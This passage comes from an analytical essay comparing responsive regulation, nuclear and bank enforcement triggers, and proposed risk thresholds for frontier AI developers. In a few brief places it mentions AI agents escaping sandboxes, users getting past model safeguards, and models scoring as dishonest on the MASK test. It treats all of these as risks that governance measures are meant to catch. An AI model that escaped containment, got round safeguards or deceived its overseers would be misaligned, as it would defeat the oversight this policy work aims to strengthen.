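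The Action Matrix and the pyramid can call for opposite responses to the same company. Suppose that the backup pump with the inadequate maintenance procedure was out of order for 60 days, which makes the finding Yellow. The plant's own engineers discovered the fault, reported it the same day, repaired the pump, rewrote the procedure and gave the inspectors every record they asked for. The NRC would still move the plant to Column 3 and send a broader supplemental inspection, while a regulator following the pyramid would stay at the bottom because the company has cooperated. A company that fights every Green finding and answers letters late would remain in Column 1 of the matrix, but a regulator following the pyramid would escalate.

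In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) report the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that punishment should be proportionate to the harm. Under the pyramid, a firm that causes widespread harm gets mild treatment if it cooperates, while a stubborn firm gets harsh treatment for a trivial violation.

The best reply is that companies punished for reporting faults will report fewer. This reasoning is behind the NRC's exemption for White findings that a plant identifies itself, though the NRC did not extend the exemption to Yellow findings.

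Regulators can reduce the conflict between responding to a firm's behavior and responding to its risk by separating scrutiny from punishment, as the NRC largely does. A cooperative plant with a broken pump gets more inspectors but no fine. This approach is sensible, but deciding how much to inspect requires a way to measure risk, which an AI regulator lacks.

### Evidence from nursing homes and large firms

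Braithwaite and Toni Makkai tested parts of the theory in Australia by interviewing the chief executives of 410 nursing homes and comparing their answers with official compliance records. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* reports partial support for the idea that homes comply better when their executives expect inspectors to catch violations, but no support for an effect of the likelihood or severity of punishment. *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite 1994), which used data on homes inspected between 1988 and 1990 in four large cities, again reports only partial support for the effect of detection.

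These results seem to count against the claim that persuasion works better when the most severe sanction available is harsher. But Australian regulators had only a narrow range of sanctions for nursing homes, so the executives did not face a full enforcement pyramid.

The evidence for beginning with persuasion is better. In another analysis of the Australian homes, Braithwaite and Makkai found that compliance improved after inspections in which managers felt inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. This trust may have caused the improvement, or inspectors may have been more trusting of managers who were already improving.

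Nielsen and Parker (2009) tested the theory more directly in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*. They asked businesses how the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) had reacted to them throughout an investigation, and how they had reacted in turn. According to Melbourne Law School's *Related Projects*, the test used the ACCC Enforcement and Compliance Survey. Parker and Nielsen's *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems* describes the survey as covering 999 of Australia's largest businesses by number of employees.

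Nielsen and Parker found little sign that the ACCC played tit-for-tat. Where it did, they found a little evidence that firms behaved better, but no change in their attitudes. They also tested Braithwaite's later version of the theory, which draws on restorative justice and puts more weight on dialogue and repairing harm. That version improved attitudes but not behavior.

In a related article on the ACCC, Parker and Nielsen found that businesses that saw the regulator as strong and fair had better attitudes and internal compliance management. Only a minority saw it as responsive. The survey therefore mainly shows how rarely a regulator follows the theory, even in Australia, where much of the theory comes from. The survey also relies on firms' memories and beliefs about the regulator, which may differ from what it did.

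A recent American experiment, however, found that a warning about inspections improved compliance more than information or persuasion did, though the regulator had put no new resources into enforcement. In *Sending a Message*, Short, Toffel and colleagues (2026) worked with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted building contractors to get a certificate for safe work around lead paint. The agency sent letters to 20,000 contractors in California, randomly assigning each one plain information, a warning about inspections, a description of the business they could win with a certificate, or an appeal to protect their community.

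Scholz's model could have predicted this result. There were many contractors and the agency hardly ever inspected them, so they had little continuing relationship to protect. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a regulator that deals with the same few companies every month.

### Objections

Baldwin and Black point out that escalating step by step makes little sense when one failure could be catastrophic. The disaster could happen while the regulator is still giving advice. Ayres and Braithwaite would revoke the licenses of firms that respond to neither persuasion nor fines, but the regulator would have to recognize such a firm in time, and a well-meaning firm can also cause a disaster. Baldwin and Black mention a more useful suggestion from Gunningham, Grabosky and Sinclair, who would put more emphasis on controls that apply beforehand, such as screening.

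The pyramid also assumes that the firm can tell what the regulator wants. In a 2005 study for Britain's environment department, Baldwin and Black found that three bodies shared enforcement of the rules on identifying cattle. When several regulators make demands at once, the firm hears what Baldwin and Black call "white noise", and it may not recognise one regulator's escalation as a response to anything it did.

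Some firms pay little attention to any regulator because competition matters far more to them. Others meet the regulator too rarely for tit-for-tat to work. Politics may also keep the regulator from escalating, and some sanctions, such as revoking a major utility's license, are so severe that nobody believes the regulator would impose them.

Braithwaite later changed the theory to answer some of these criticisms. Negotiation remains the starting point, but the next step depends on the kind of firm. The regulator keeps talking to firms that want to comply, threatens those that calculate whether to comply, and shuts down those that are incompetent or irrational. Officials need good judgment to sort firms this way. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of research on the theory, warns that without guidance or training their enforcement may become inconsistent or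 favor some firms. The NRC dropped its old grading program partly because critics made the same complaint about it.

Under Baldwin and Black's own proposal, "really responsive regulation", the regulator should respond not only to compliance but also to how the firm thinks and operates, the institutions around the regulator, how the regulator's tools work together, the regulator's own performance, and changes in any of these. They add that a regulator must first discover violations, and that the pyramid gives little guidance on how to do so. Their example is British sea fishing, where quotas depended on catches that boats reported themselves and many boats under-reported. The proposal is sensible, but it is closer to a list of considerations than a procedure, and Baldwin and Black themselves consider whether it may demand too much of a regulator with limited time and money.

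*Responsive Regulation* is mostly about firms that defy the regulator. According to *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite's later comparison of nursing homes in the United States, Britain and Australia, gaming and ritualism are bigger problems than defiance. If a firm completes every form but changes nothing of substance, the regulator has no refusal to punish.

### Frontier AI developers on the pyramid

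One clear advantage of the pyramid for AI is that it works without a risk model. Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that regulators must rely mostly on persuasion where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) takes a similar position on frontier AI, recommending that governments start with broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and that regulators and outside parties closely oversee how developers apply them. Before releasing a system, for instance, developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough. The paper would reserve this heavy oversight for frontier developers and treat most AI companies more lightly.

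*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists sanctions that a regulator could escalate to: publicly naming developers that break the rules, fining them, or keeping their products off the market. The regulator would also need powers to demand information, visit sites and require audits.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) explicitly apply responsive regulation to frontier AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that these evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything, and that a warning has little force if the company knows no order will follow.

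They would replace the evaluators with a supervisor paid from a pooled fund. The supervisor would take a concern to a named senior person in the company, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the top, someone who does not report to the chief executive could halt any of three actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
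- letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox, the sealed environment used for testing

This arrangement could start as a contract, and a law could later make it durable. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that the theories they draw on do not prove the measures will work.

Scholz's conditions may hold only partly for frontier AI companies. The companies are certainly repeat players. Rosenbacke and colleagues address their proposal first to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company, and a regulator would deal with each of them all the time. But a company may care little about its future relations with the regulator if it thinks the next model could decide the race. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier.

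Suppose, hypothetically, that a company would gain $1 billion by releasing a model before its safety tests are finished, and that it gives its next encounter with the regulator half the weight of this one. A sanction imposed at that next encounter would have to cost the company more than $2 billion to deter the early release, or more than $4 billion if the company expected the regulator to follow through only half the time.

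Such a sanction would be hard to impose on these companies. Governments rely on some of them for their own operations, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, and investors have committed a great deal of capital to their growth. Anthropic alone made agreements for computing power worth up to an estimated $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Closing a leading developer would be like revoking a major utility's license. The three stops are more believable because each blocks one action and leaves the company in business. Even so, Ayres and Braithwaite warn that an agency that rarely uses its great powers can lose its authority if it is defeated the first time it tries. An AI regulator would probably have to win its first case against a company with excellent lawyers.

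A regulator that oversees only about five companies is also easier for them to win over. The study of 96 Australian agencies found more cooperative enforcement where an agency oversaw few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back, and hired many of them from that industry. An AI regulator would probably meet all these conditions. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the same conditions encourage capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee.

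Their remedy, which they call tripartism, is to give a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to sue. Elected union safety representatives have played a similar role in Australian workplaces. In AI, though, some of that information would be dangerous to share, such as the details of how a model helped with a biological weapon. Vetted experts could see it, but the group's ordinary members could not, and the public would have to trust the experts much as it now has to trust the regulator. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a partial solution, in which the supervisor reads the full record of a decision while the public learns who made it and whether anyone challenged it.

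Developers that operate internationally may hear "white noise" too, since the EU's sequence of powers applies to them alongside whatever American authorities demand.

The objection about catastrophe is the hardest to meet. Tests before release poorly predict a model's real risks, so a developer can be completely open with the regulator and still be wrong about what its model can do. The regulator therefore can't judge the danger from the developer's good attitude. It can start with a conversation about late reports or broken promises, but for a training run or release that might cause irreversible harm, it would need a stop that applies under conditions set beforehand, however cooperative the company is. Someone must also be willing to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse, voiced concerns for years and used many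 of its tools, but never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

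## Bank capital triggers: a test of mandatory escalation

American banking law leaves regulators less choice than the Swiss regulator had with Credit Suisse. Under prompt corrective action, which Congress created in 1991, regulators must tighten restrictions on a bank as its capital shrinks, and must normally close it within 90 days once its capital is almost gone. These measures go further than the NRC's fixed responses, which are mostly extra inspections. Hundreds of banks have gone through the process, so there is good evidence on how well it works.

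### Why Congress took discretion away

A bank's capital is, roughly, the value of what it owns minus what it owes. Losses on bad loans use up capital before they threaten depositors. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays most American depositors if their bank fails, using a fund that banks pay into. The owners of a bank with no capital left have a reason to gamble, because they keep the winnings and the fund covers the losses.

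Many lenders reached this point in the 1980s. From 1980 to 1994, 1,617 banks and 1,295 savings and loans (lenders that specialized in home mortgages) closed or needed financial help, at a cost of $197.6 billion. These figures come from *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), a joint report by the inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. Regulators had often let troubled lenders stay open for years, hoping they would grow out of their problems.

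The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied how regulators had treated 72 banks that were short of capital at the start of 1988. The regulators preferred to cooperate with banks and had wide discretion over when to get tougher. They often knew what was wrong but did not get it fixed, even at banks that had repeatedly broken the rules. They stayed near the bottom of the enforcement pyramid with banks that were not cooperating.

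GAO proposed "tripwires" that would force regulators to act. The first would be triggered by unsafe management while a bank still looked healthy, because by the time capital fell below the minimum it was often too late. The regulators objected that they could not quantify the quality of management and needed to consider each bank's circumstances. GAO replied that they could quantify it, and that tripwires would reduce their discretion without eliminating it.

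Congress put the capital triggers in section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act and meant section 39 to supply earlier ones. Section 39 originally required numerical standards for a bank's loan quality and earnings, with formal action against banks that missed them. In 1994, after complaints about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the numerical requirement and allowed regulators to issue guidelines instead. From 2006 to March 2010, only one of the four federal regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, made much use of section 39. Because the early triggers had become optional, mandatory action depended on the capital triggers, which came late.

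### The categories

Regulators sort banks into categories by three ratios. The total capital ratio and the Tier 1 ratio divide capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. Tier 1 is mostly the owners' equity, and total capital adds weaker buffers such as some long-term debt. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by all assets, whatever their risk. A bank that misses any one minimum drops a category.

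The table gives the ratios in force during the 2008 crisis. Regulators raised the Tier 1 requirements in 2015 and added a fourth ratio.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Leverage | Main required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | No new deposits through brokers without FDIC permission |
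| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 4% | below 4% | No dividends; limits on growth; a plan to restore capital, generally within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 3% | below 3% | Also at least one stronger measure, normally including an order to sell shares or merge; no executive bonuses without approval |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | A receiver or conservator takes over within 90 days, unless regulators document a better course |

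Some of these restrictions, such as the one on dividends, apply automatically as soon as a bank's capital falls. Regulators have more say over closure. Under the U.S. Code, a regulator can take another action instead if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that action would work better. It must justify that choice again every 90 days. The regulator must close the bank if its average capital is still critically low in the quarter that begins 270 days after it became critically undercapitalized. The only exception is for a bank that is improving on several measures and that the heads of the regulator and the FDIC certify as viable.

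Like the NRC, a bank regulator that wants to depart from the table has to write down its reasons and persuade someone else. If a failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the law also requires an inspector general to report on why, including how the regulator supervised the bank.

### One bank's slide

Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets and $940 million in debts, mostly deposits. Its capital is $60 million, or 6% of assets. Over the next year, some of its loans go bad. The table tracks only the leverage ratio.

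| Quarter | Loss | Assets | Capital | Leverage ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | $1,000 million | $60 million | 6.0% | Well capitalized |
| 1 | $15 million | $985 million | $45 million | 4.6% | Adequately capitalized |
| 2 | $10 million | $975 million | $35 million | 3.6% | Undercapitalized |
| 3 | $10 million | $965 million | $25 million | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalized |
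| 4 | $10 million | $955 million | $15 million | 1.6% | Critically undercapitalized |

In the first quarter, the bank loses unrestricted access to brokered deposits, which can be raised and withdrawn quickly. In the second, it stops paying dividends, stops growing and starts writing its plan. In the third, its regulator will normally order it to raise capital or find a buyer, and in the fourth, the 90 days begin. The bank has fallen from the top category to the bottom after losing only 4.5% of its original assets. If it recorded all of those losses in one quarter, it would skip every step in between.

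In practice, banks often skipped steps. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) follows eight unnamed banks. Regulators had one of them on a watch list by the end of 2007. In July 2008 examiners cut its overall rating by two grades, and in August they took their first enforcement action. Its capital did not trigger prompt corrective action until the end of September 2009, 21 months after the watch list, and by then it was critically undercapitalized. It later failed.

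### What happened after 2007

Between January 2006 and September 2010, GAO counted 569 banks that fell into one of the three undercapitalized categories. Of these, 270 failed, 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period, and 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund. Only 30 were open and neither undercapitalized nor on the problem list. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the process.

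All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that never triggered the process. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, going through the process was associated with losses one to three percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Regulators largely did what the law required. They closed 105 of 117 critically undercapitalized banks within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days, according to the inspectors general. The 325 failures through 2010 still cost an estimated $82.4 billion.

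Prompt closure was expensive because the banks' books overstated the value of their assets. One quarter before failure, the median bank in this crisis still reported equity of 1.76% of assets, compared with less than zero in the 1980s and early 1990s. By book value, regulators were closing banks before they became insolvent. But when the FDIC's advisers valued the assets of 190 failed banks, the median discount from book value was 36%. At that discount, the bank in the example would have assets worth about $611 million and debts of $940 million. It would be $329 million short, although its accounts had shown a $15 million cushion. The FDIC can often recover more than these valuations imply by selling a bank's assets gradually, but not enough to close such a gap.

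The rule may still have helped despite these results. Regulators told GAO that banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and a bank that avoided trouble this way would not appear among the failures. Officials also said that the 90-day deadline helped state regulators close banks despite pressure to wait, and gave potential buyers time to study the loans, which led to higher bids. The Comptroller of the Currency partly credited the law for the absence of bank failures between June 2004 and February 2007, but this is weak evidence because the economy was doing well in those years.

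### Why the trigger came late

Examiners usually knew a bank was in trouble long before its capital ratios showed it. They rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes, and give it an overall rating on the same scale. The figures below come from different samples of failed banks, but the order of events is clear.

| Warning | Median time before failure |
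|---|---|
| Regulators put the bank on a watch list | 631 days |
| Examiners gave it an overall rating of 3 | 508 days |
| Examiners gave it an overall rating of 4 or 5 | 275 days |
| Its capital fell below the minimum | 107 days |

Capital is a lagging indicator because a loan keeps its value on the books until the bank admits that the borrower may not repay. Banks are slow to admit this, and often do so only after an examination. Between 2008 and November 2010, about half of the FDIC-supervised banks rated 5 had to make material corrections to their financial reports, which generally lowered their capital. Nearly all of the 45 national banks that failed between January 2008 and July 2010 had comfortably exceeded the "well capitalized" level a year before failing.

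GAO tested other indicators and found several that gave warning of failure one to two years ahead. In early 2007, problem loans made up 1.3% of assets at banks that later failed and 0.6% at healthy ones. A year later the figures were 4.5% and 1.3%. GAO combined such measures in a statistical model and applied it to the banks that later failed without triggering prompt corrective action. As of early 2008, their average estimated chance of failing within a year was about 20%, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

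An earlier trigger would also have restricted many banks that were going to survive. If a regulator used an accurate model to restrict every bank with a 20% chance of failing, four of those banks would survive for every one that failed. Examiners' judgments had the same drawback. From 2006 to March 2010, examiners put 679 banks on the problem list whose capital never fell below the minimum, and only 25 of those had failed by the end of 2010. Of the 489 banks that fell below the minimum, 291 failed. Some of the 679 may have survived because regulators stepped in, so the comparison may exaggerate the false alarms, but an automatic order to stop growing would still have restricted many sound banks.

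GAO recommended that regulators consider adding an earlier trigger, and the regulators generally agreed. In December 2011, a council of the main financial regulators sent Congress a report on possible changes, according to CLMR's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Reports to Congress on Prompt Corrective Action* (2011). The 2024 text of the law still ties the mandatory steps to capital.

Regulators could have acted on the early warnings under their ordinary powers, but they often waited. Of 60 failed banks that GAO reviewed from January 2008 to June 2009, half had received no enforcement action more than 180 days before they failed, and 28% had received none more than 90 days before. These shares fell to 22% and 8% after June 2009, so regulators became quicker once the crisis was obvious. Examiners told the inspectors general that a bank's strong earnings and capital seemed to limit what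 they could demand of it, and earlier examiners had said much the same about the 1980s.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies, failed on March 10, 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Its capital ratios had not triggered mandatory action. The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised the bank, reviewed its own work and concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix known problems quickly.

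Silicon Valley Bank and its parent company had 31 open supervisory findings when the bank failed. That was about three times as many as their peers had, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. One finding dated from June 2019. Supervisors can mark a finding as needing attention or immediate attention, but they had no published table setting out what to do about a bank with 31 open findings.

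The Federal Reserve's chapter on supervision shows how slowly supervisors escalated. The parent company passed $100 billion in assets in 2021 and moved to a new team that supervised larger banks. In November that year, the team found that the company's management of liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, was below expectations. Team members considered rating its governance "Deficient-1", the third of four grades. They and other Federal Reserve staff decided they lacked the evidence, partly because the previous team had rated the company satisfactory only months earlier. They postponed the rating to allow for another examination and did not issue it until August 17, 2022.

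A Deficient-1 rating normally led to an informal enforcement action, in this case a written agreement with the bank. The agreement was still a draft when the bank failed almost seven months after the rating. Several offices had to review it, and some of their staff wanted to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it. On December 1, 2022, the supervisors warned senior officials that clients had withdrawn $49 billion that year and that interest rates had left the bank with material unrealized losses on its securities. Those losses would reduce earnings only if the bank had to sell the securities. In October the Federal Reserve had again given the company its best rating for capital.

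Staff told the reviewers that leaders had pressed them to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting, though this was not a written policy. Resources were also tight, as the banking industry's assets grew by 37% between 2016 and 2022 while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%.

Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) drew a different lesson, arguing that supervision had drifted from the safety of banks toward something like management consulting, and that tougher supervision alone would not help. The list of findings partly supports this view. About thirteen of the 31 concerned computer systems, data and cybersecurity. Six concerned liquidity, and only one, opened in November 2022, concerned the bank's models for measuring its exposure to interest rates. A regulator that doesn't rate its findings by risk can easily bury the important ones.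 But the six liquidity findings had been open for 16 months, and two required immediate attention, so the supervisors had identified one of the right problems and still moved slowly.

The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended telling supervisors to weigh future risks as well as financial indicators. GAO had made a similar point about tripwires in 1991.

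In November 2025 the Federal Reserve began allowing a large bank holding company with one Deficient-1 rating to count as "well managed", a status that affects its freedom to expand. Previously, even one such rating ruled that status out. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had one Deficient-1 and two passing ratings in August 2022, so under the new rule it would have counted as well managed seven months before the collapse.

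### Credit Suisse

Supervisors found even more problems at Credit Suisse. The Swiss regulator FINMA says it carried out 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that the bank had to address, 113 of them high or critical risks. Clients kept withdrawing money, and in March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over the bank.

Rosenbacke and colleagues emphasize that FINMA had a strong power it held back from using. FINMA said it had exhausted its options, and it asked for new powers to fine banks and to hold individual senior managers responsible. These accounts are compatible, because a regulator that can write critical letters and take over a global bank, but cannot impose a fine, lacks the intermediate sanctions that Ayres and Braithwaite thought essential. Such a regulator will hesitate to use its strongest power.

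Discretion also affected the indicator itself. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later criticized FINMA for granting Credit Suisse relief in 2017 from part of its capital requirements, which made the bank look stronger than it was. A fixed trigger would have helped little if the regulator could adjust the number that set it off.

### What banks have that AI developers lack

Bank capital is a late indicator, but it measures the right thing, which is how many dollars a bank can lose before it fails, whether from mortgages, fraud or bad luck. AI developers have no equivalent measure. A test may show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but nobody can add up a developer's safeguards and calculate how much more could go wrong before they fail.

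Banking also has enough failures to learn from. GAO compared 295 failed banks with healthy ones and identified which indicators had given warning. An AI regulator would have to choose its thresholds without such a record, and would want to avoid the failures needed to build one.

The consequences of acting late also differ. When a bank fails, the FDIC repays the insured depositors and usually sells what is left to another bank. The $82.4 billion was a large loss, but banks eventually refilled the fund through their premiums. A trigger that came equally late would be useless against a model that had already helped someone release a pathogen.

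Some of the design could transfer to AI without an equivalent of the capital ratio. Undercapitalized banks must stop growing while they prepare a plan and the regulator considers it. This restriction is much milder than closure and therefore easier to make automatic. An AI regulator could similarly bar a developer from releasing a more capable model until it had submitted an acceptable plan for fixing a serious problem. The regulator would still have to decide which problems were serious.

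The time a supervisory finding stays open could also trigger escalation. The Federal Reserve could not have calculated Silicon Valley Bank's chance of failing from its list of findings, but it knew how long each one had been open. A rule that sent every overdue finding to a more senior official, and then required a formal order, would not have needed a risk model. The same rule could apply to AI developers, including to problems reported by evaluators working inside them. Its weakness is that supervisors under pressure could set generous deadlines or close findings too easily, so someone outside the regulator would need to check a sample of the closed findings.

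## Indicators that AI developers could report

Nobody can calculate an equivalent of a bank's capital ratio for an AI developer, but a developer could report other numbers. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in detail how to choose them and what should happen when one crosses a threshold. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organization that studies how AI companies manage risk. They took the method from aviation and nuclear power after finding that AI companies' safety policies rarely drew on those industries and that no developer had explicitly stated how much risk was too much.

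### From tolerable risk to a pair of thresholds

The method begins with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Ideally it combines a probability, a severity and a period, such as less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in economic damage. Where the harm can't be priced, Campos and colleagues would accept a described scenario in place of the dollar figure, as in a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

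They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. The Federal Aviation Administration does something similar for aircraft, allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Without such a regulator, developers still choose a tolerance whenever they decide their safeguards are good enough, but outsiders cannot tell what it is.

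The next step is risk modeling. Analysts map how a model could contribute to harm and estimate a probability for each step, much as a PRA traces the path from a broken pipe to a damaged core. For AI, many of the estimates would have to come from experts. For example, a panel could identify which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. The tasks the panel chose would make up a test whose score corresponded to an estimated level of real-world risk.

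The risk model yields two thresholds, one for a key risk indicator (KRI) and one for a key control indicator (KCI). A KRI is a measurable sign that an AI model's risk has reached a set level, most often a score on a test of what the model can do. A KCI is a measurable sign that safeguards are strong enough for that level of risk. If the AI model reaches the KRI threshold, the developer must meet the matching KCI threshold or pause development until it can.

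Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, needs protection at "security level 3". Security levels grade how well a company can protect a model from theft. Together, the score threshold and the security threshold would keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%.

Control indicators come in three kinds. Containment indicators cover theft of the model's weights and, for AI agents, escape. Deployment indicators cover misuse of a model already in use, such as the number of conversations per month that get around its safeguards. Assurance indicators would give positive evidence that a model capable of great harm will not cause it, such as the share of its network that researchers can explain. As of early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no assurance method for language models that gave strong guarantees.

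### One pair in numbers

Invented figures show how the pieces fit together. Suppose that 20 criminal groups a year try to use a model for an attack that could cause $500 million in damage. Experts estimate that a model scoring 60% on the hacking test adds two percentage points to a group's chance of success, provided that the group gets past the safeguards. Then, approximately:

added yearly risk = groups that try × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of success

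With a tolerance of 1%, the share of groups that get past the safeguards can be at most 1% ÷ (20 × 2%) = 2.5%. The KRI threshold is therefore a score of 60%, and the KCI threshold is a failure rate of 2.5%. If a later model scores 80% and adds five percentage points to each group's chance, the permitted failure rate falls to 1%.

Any two of tolerance, capability and safeguards determine the third. If the developer's best safeguards let 4% of groups through, the model that scores 60% produces a yearly risk of 1.6%. The developer can improve the safeguards, hold the model back, or ask whoever set the tolerance to accept 1.6%. Campos and colleagues expect that developers will usually have few safeguards to choose from for the most serious risks, so in practice developers would have to limit the model's abilities.

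Theft uses up part of the same allowance, because a thief with the weights has no safeguards to get past. If one of these groups has a 10% chance per year of stealing the model, theft adds 10% × 2% = 0.2% to the yearly risk. That leaves 0.8% for misuse, so the permitted failure rate drops from 2.5% to 2%. This is why Campos and colleagues call the tolerance a "budget".

The inputs to this calculation are guesses. If 100 groups try instead of 20, the 2.5% failure rate produces a risk of about 5%, five times the tolerance. The NRC's analysts at least start from recorded failure rates for pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records of criminals using AI to cause $500 million in damage. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking capabilities to risks in this way is still difficult. The calculation is still worth doing, mainly because it puts the guesses in writing, so an outsider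 who thinks 20 groups is too few can say so and show how the risk changes.

The fixed response is also much harsher than the extra inspections in the Action Matrix, since a developer that missed its KCI threshold would have to stop developing the model. A company facing this would probably dispute the estimates behind the threshold. A regulator would probably need milder steps first, such as limiting who may use the model.

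### What developers publish

By mid-2025 more than a dozen companies had published frameworks for managing severe risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report describes two kinds of threshold that companies use in sequence. Enabling capability thresholds mark abilities that could lead to extreme harm without extra safeguards. Acceptable deployment thresholds determine whether the company may release the model, or train it further, once the safeguards are in place.

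The thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks resemble key risk indicator (KRI) and key control indicator (KCI) thresholds, but hardly any of them are numbers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that the existing figures often come from consulting experts. According to the brief, a threshold indicates when a model warrants deeper inspection. A White rating does much the same for a reactor, but under the AI frameworks the company normally inspects itself.

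The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, compared eight companies in *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). It found no public framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had mostly qualitative risk indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each had one threshold that was more quantitative, for AI that speeds up AI research, but neither had clearly mapped its indicators to particular tests. Meta had no control indicators to match its risk indicators.

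The exception was xAI, Elon Musk's company, which had set numerical limits. Its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The institute objected that xAI had not connected these numbers to any specific threat or safeguard. The limit on dishonesty also shows that a numerical threshold can be very loose. Still, the share of restricted questions a model answers is a measure of control, and the sort of number a regulator could use.

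Some companies may be closer to having key control indicators (KCIs) than their frameworks suggest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 6% for its KCIs, but that developer already scored each risk out of 64, both before and after applying its safeguards. According to the assessment, a ceiling on the second score would have been a KCI.

Companies also disagree about what to measure risk against. Anthropic's 2025 framework compared a model's abilities with the tools available in 2023, while Meta counted only "net new" outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools, including rival models. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor had released a similar model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it had to confirm that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and remain more protective than the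 competitor.

The Forum warns that comparing each model only with its rivals can produce "risk creep". If ten models each add 0.3 percentage points to the risk of a disaster and the limit per model is 0.5, all ten pass and the total risk rises by three points. A regulator that wants to publish its responses in advance needs thresholds that stay the same when a competitor releases a riskier model.

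*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts care more about who checks a threshold than about whether it is a number. In autumn 2024, the survey asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Not everyone answered every question.

| Statement | Average rating |
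|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Thirty-two percent of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers, the largest neutral share for any statement. Respondents from companies were less supportive than others of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 versus 1.33). The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues note that it may have implied that they are.

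### The frameworks in 2026

Several of the frameworks that the Future of Life Institute assessed have since changed, and Anthropic's changed most. Anthropic previously promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

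*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow in practice. That seems right as a judgment on Anthropic's candor. But it poses a problem for regulators hoping to adopt companies' thresholds, because the company with the longest experience of writing them now says it cannot fully specify them. In return, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, so outsiders at least get regular information.

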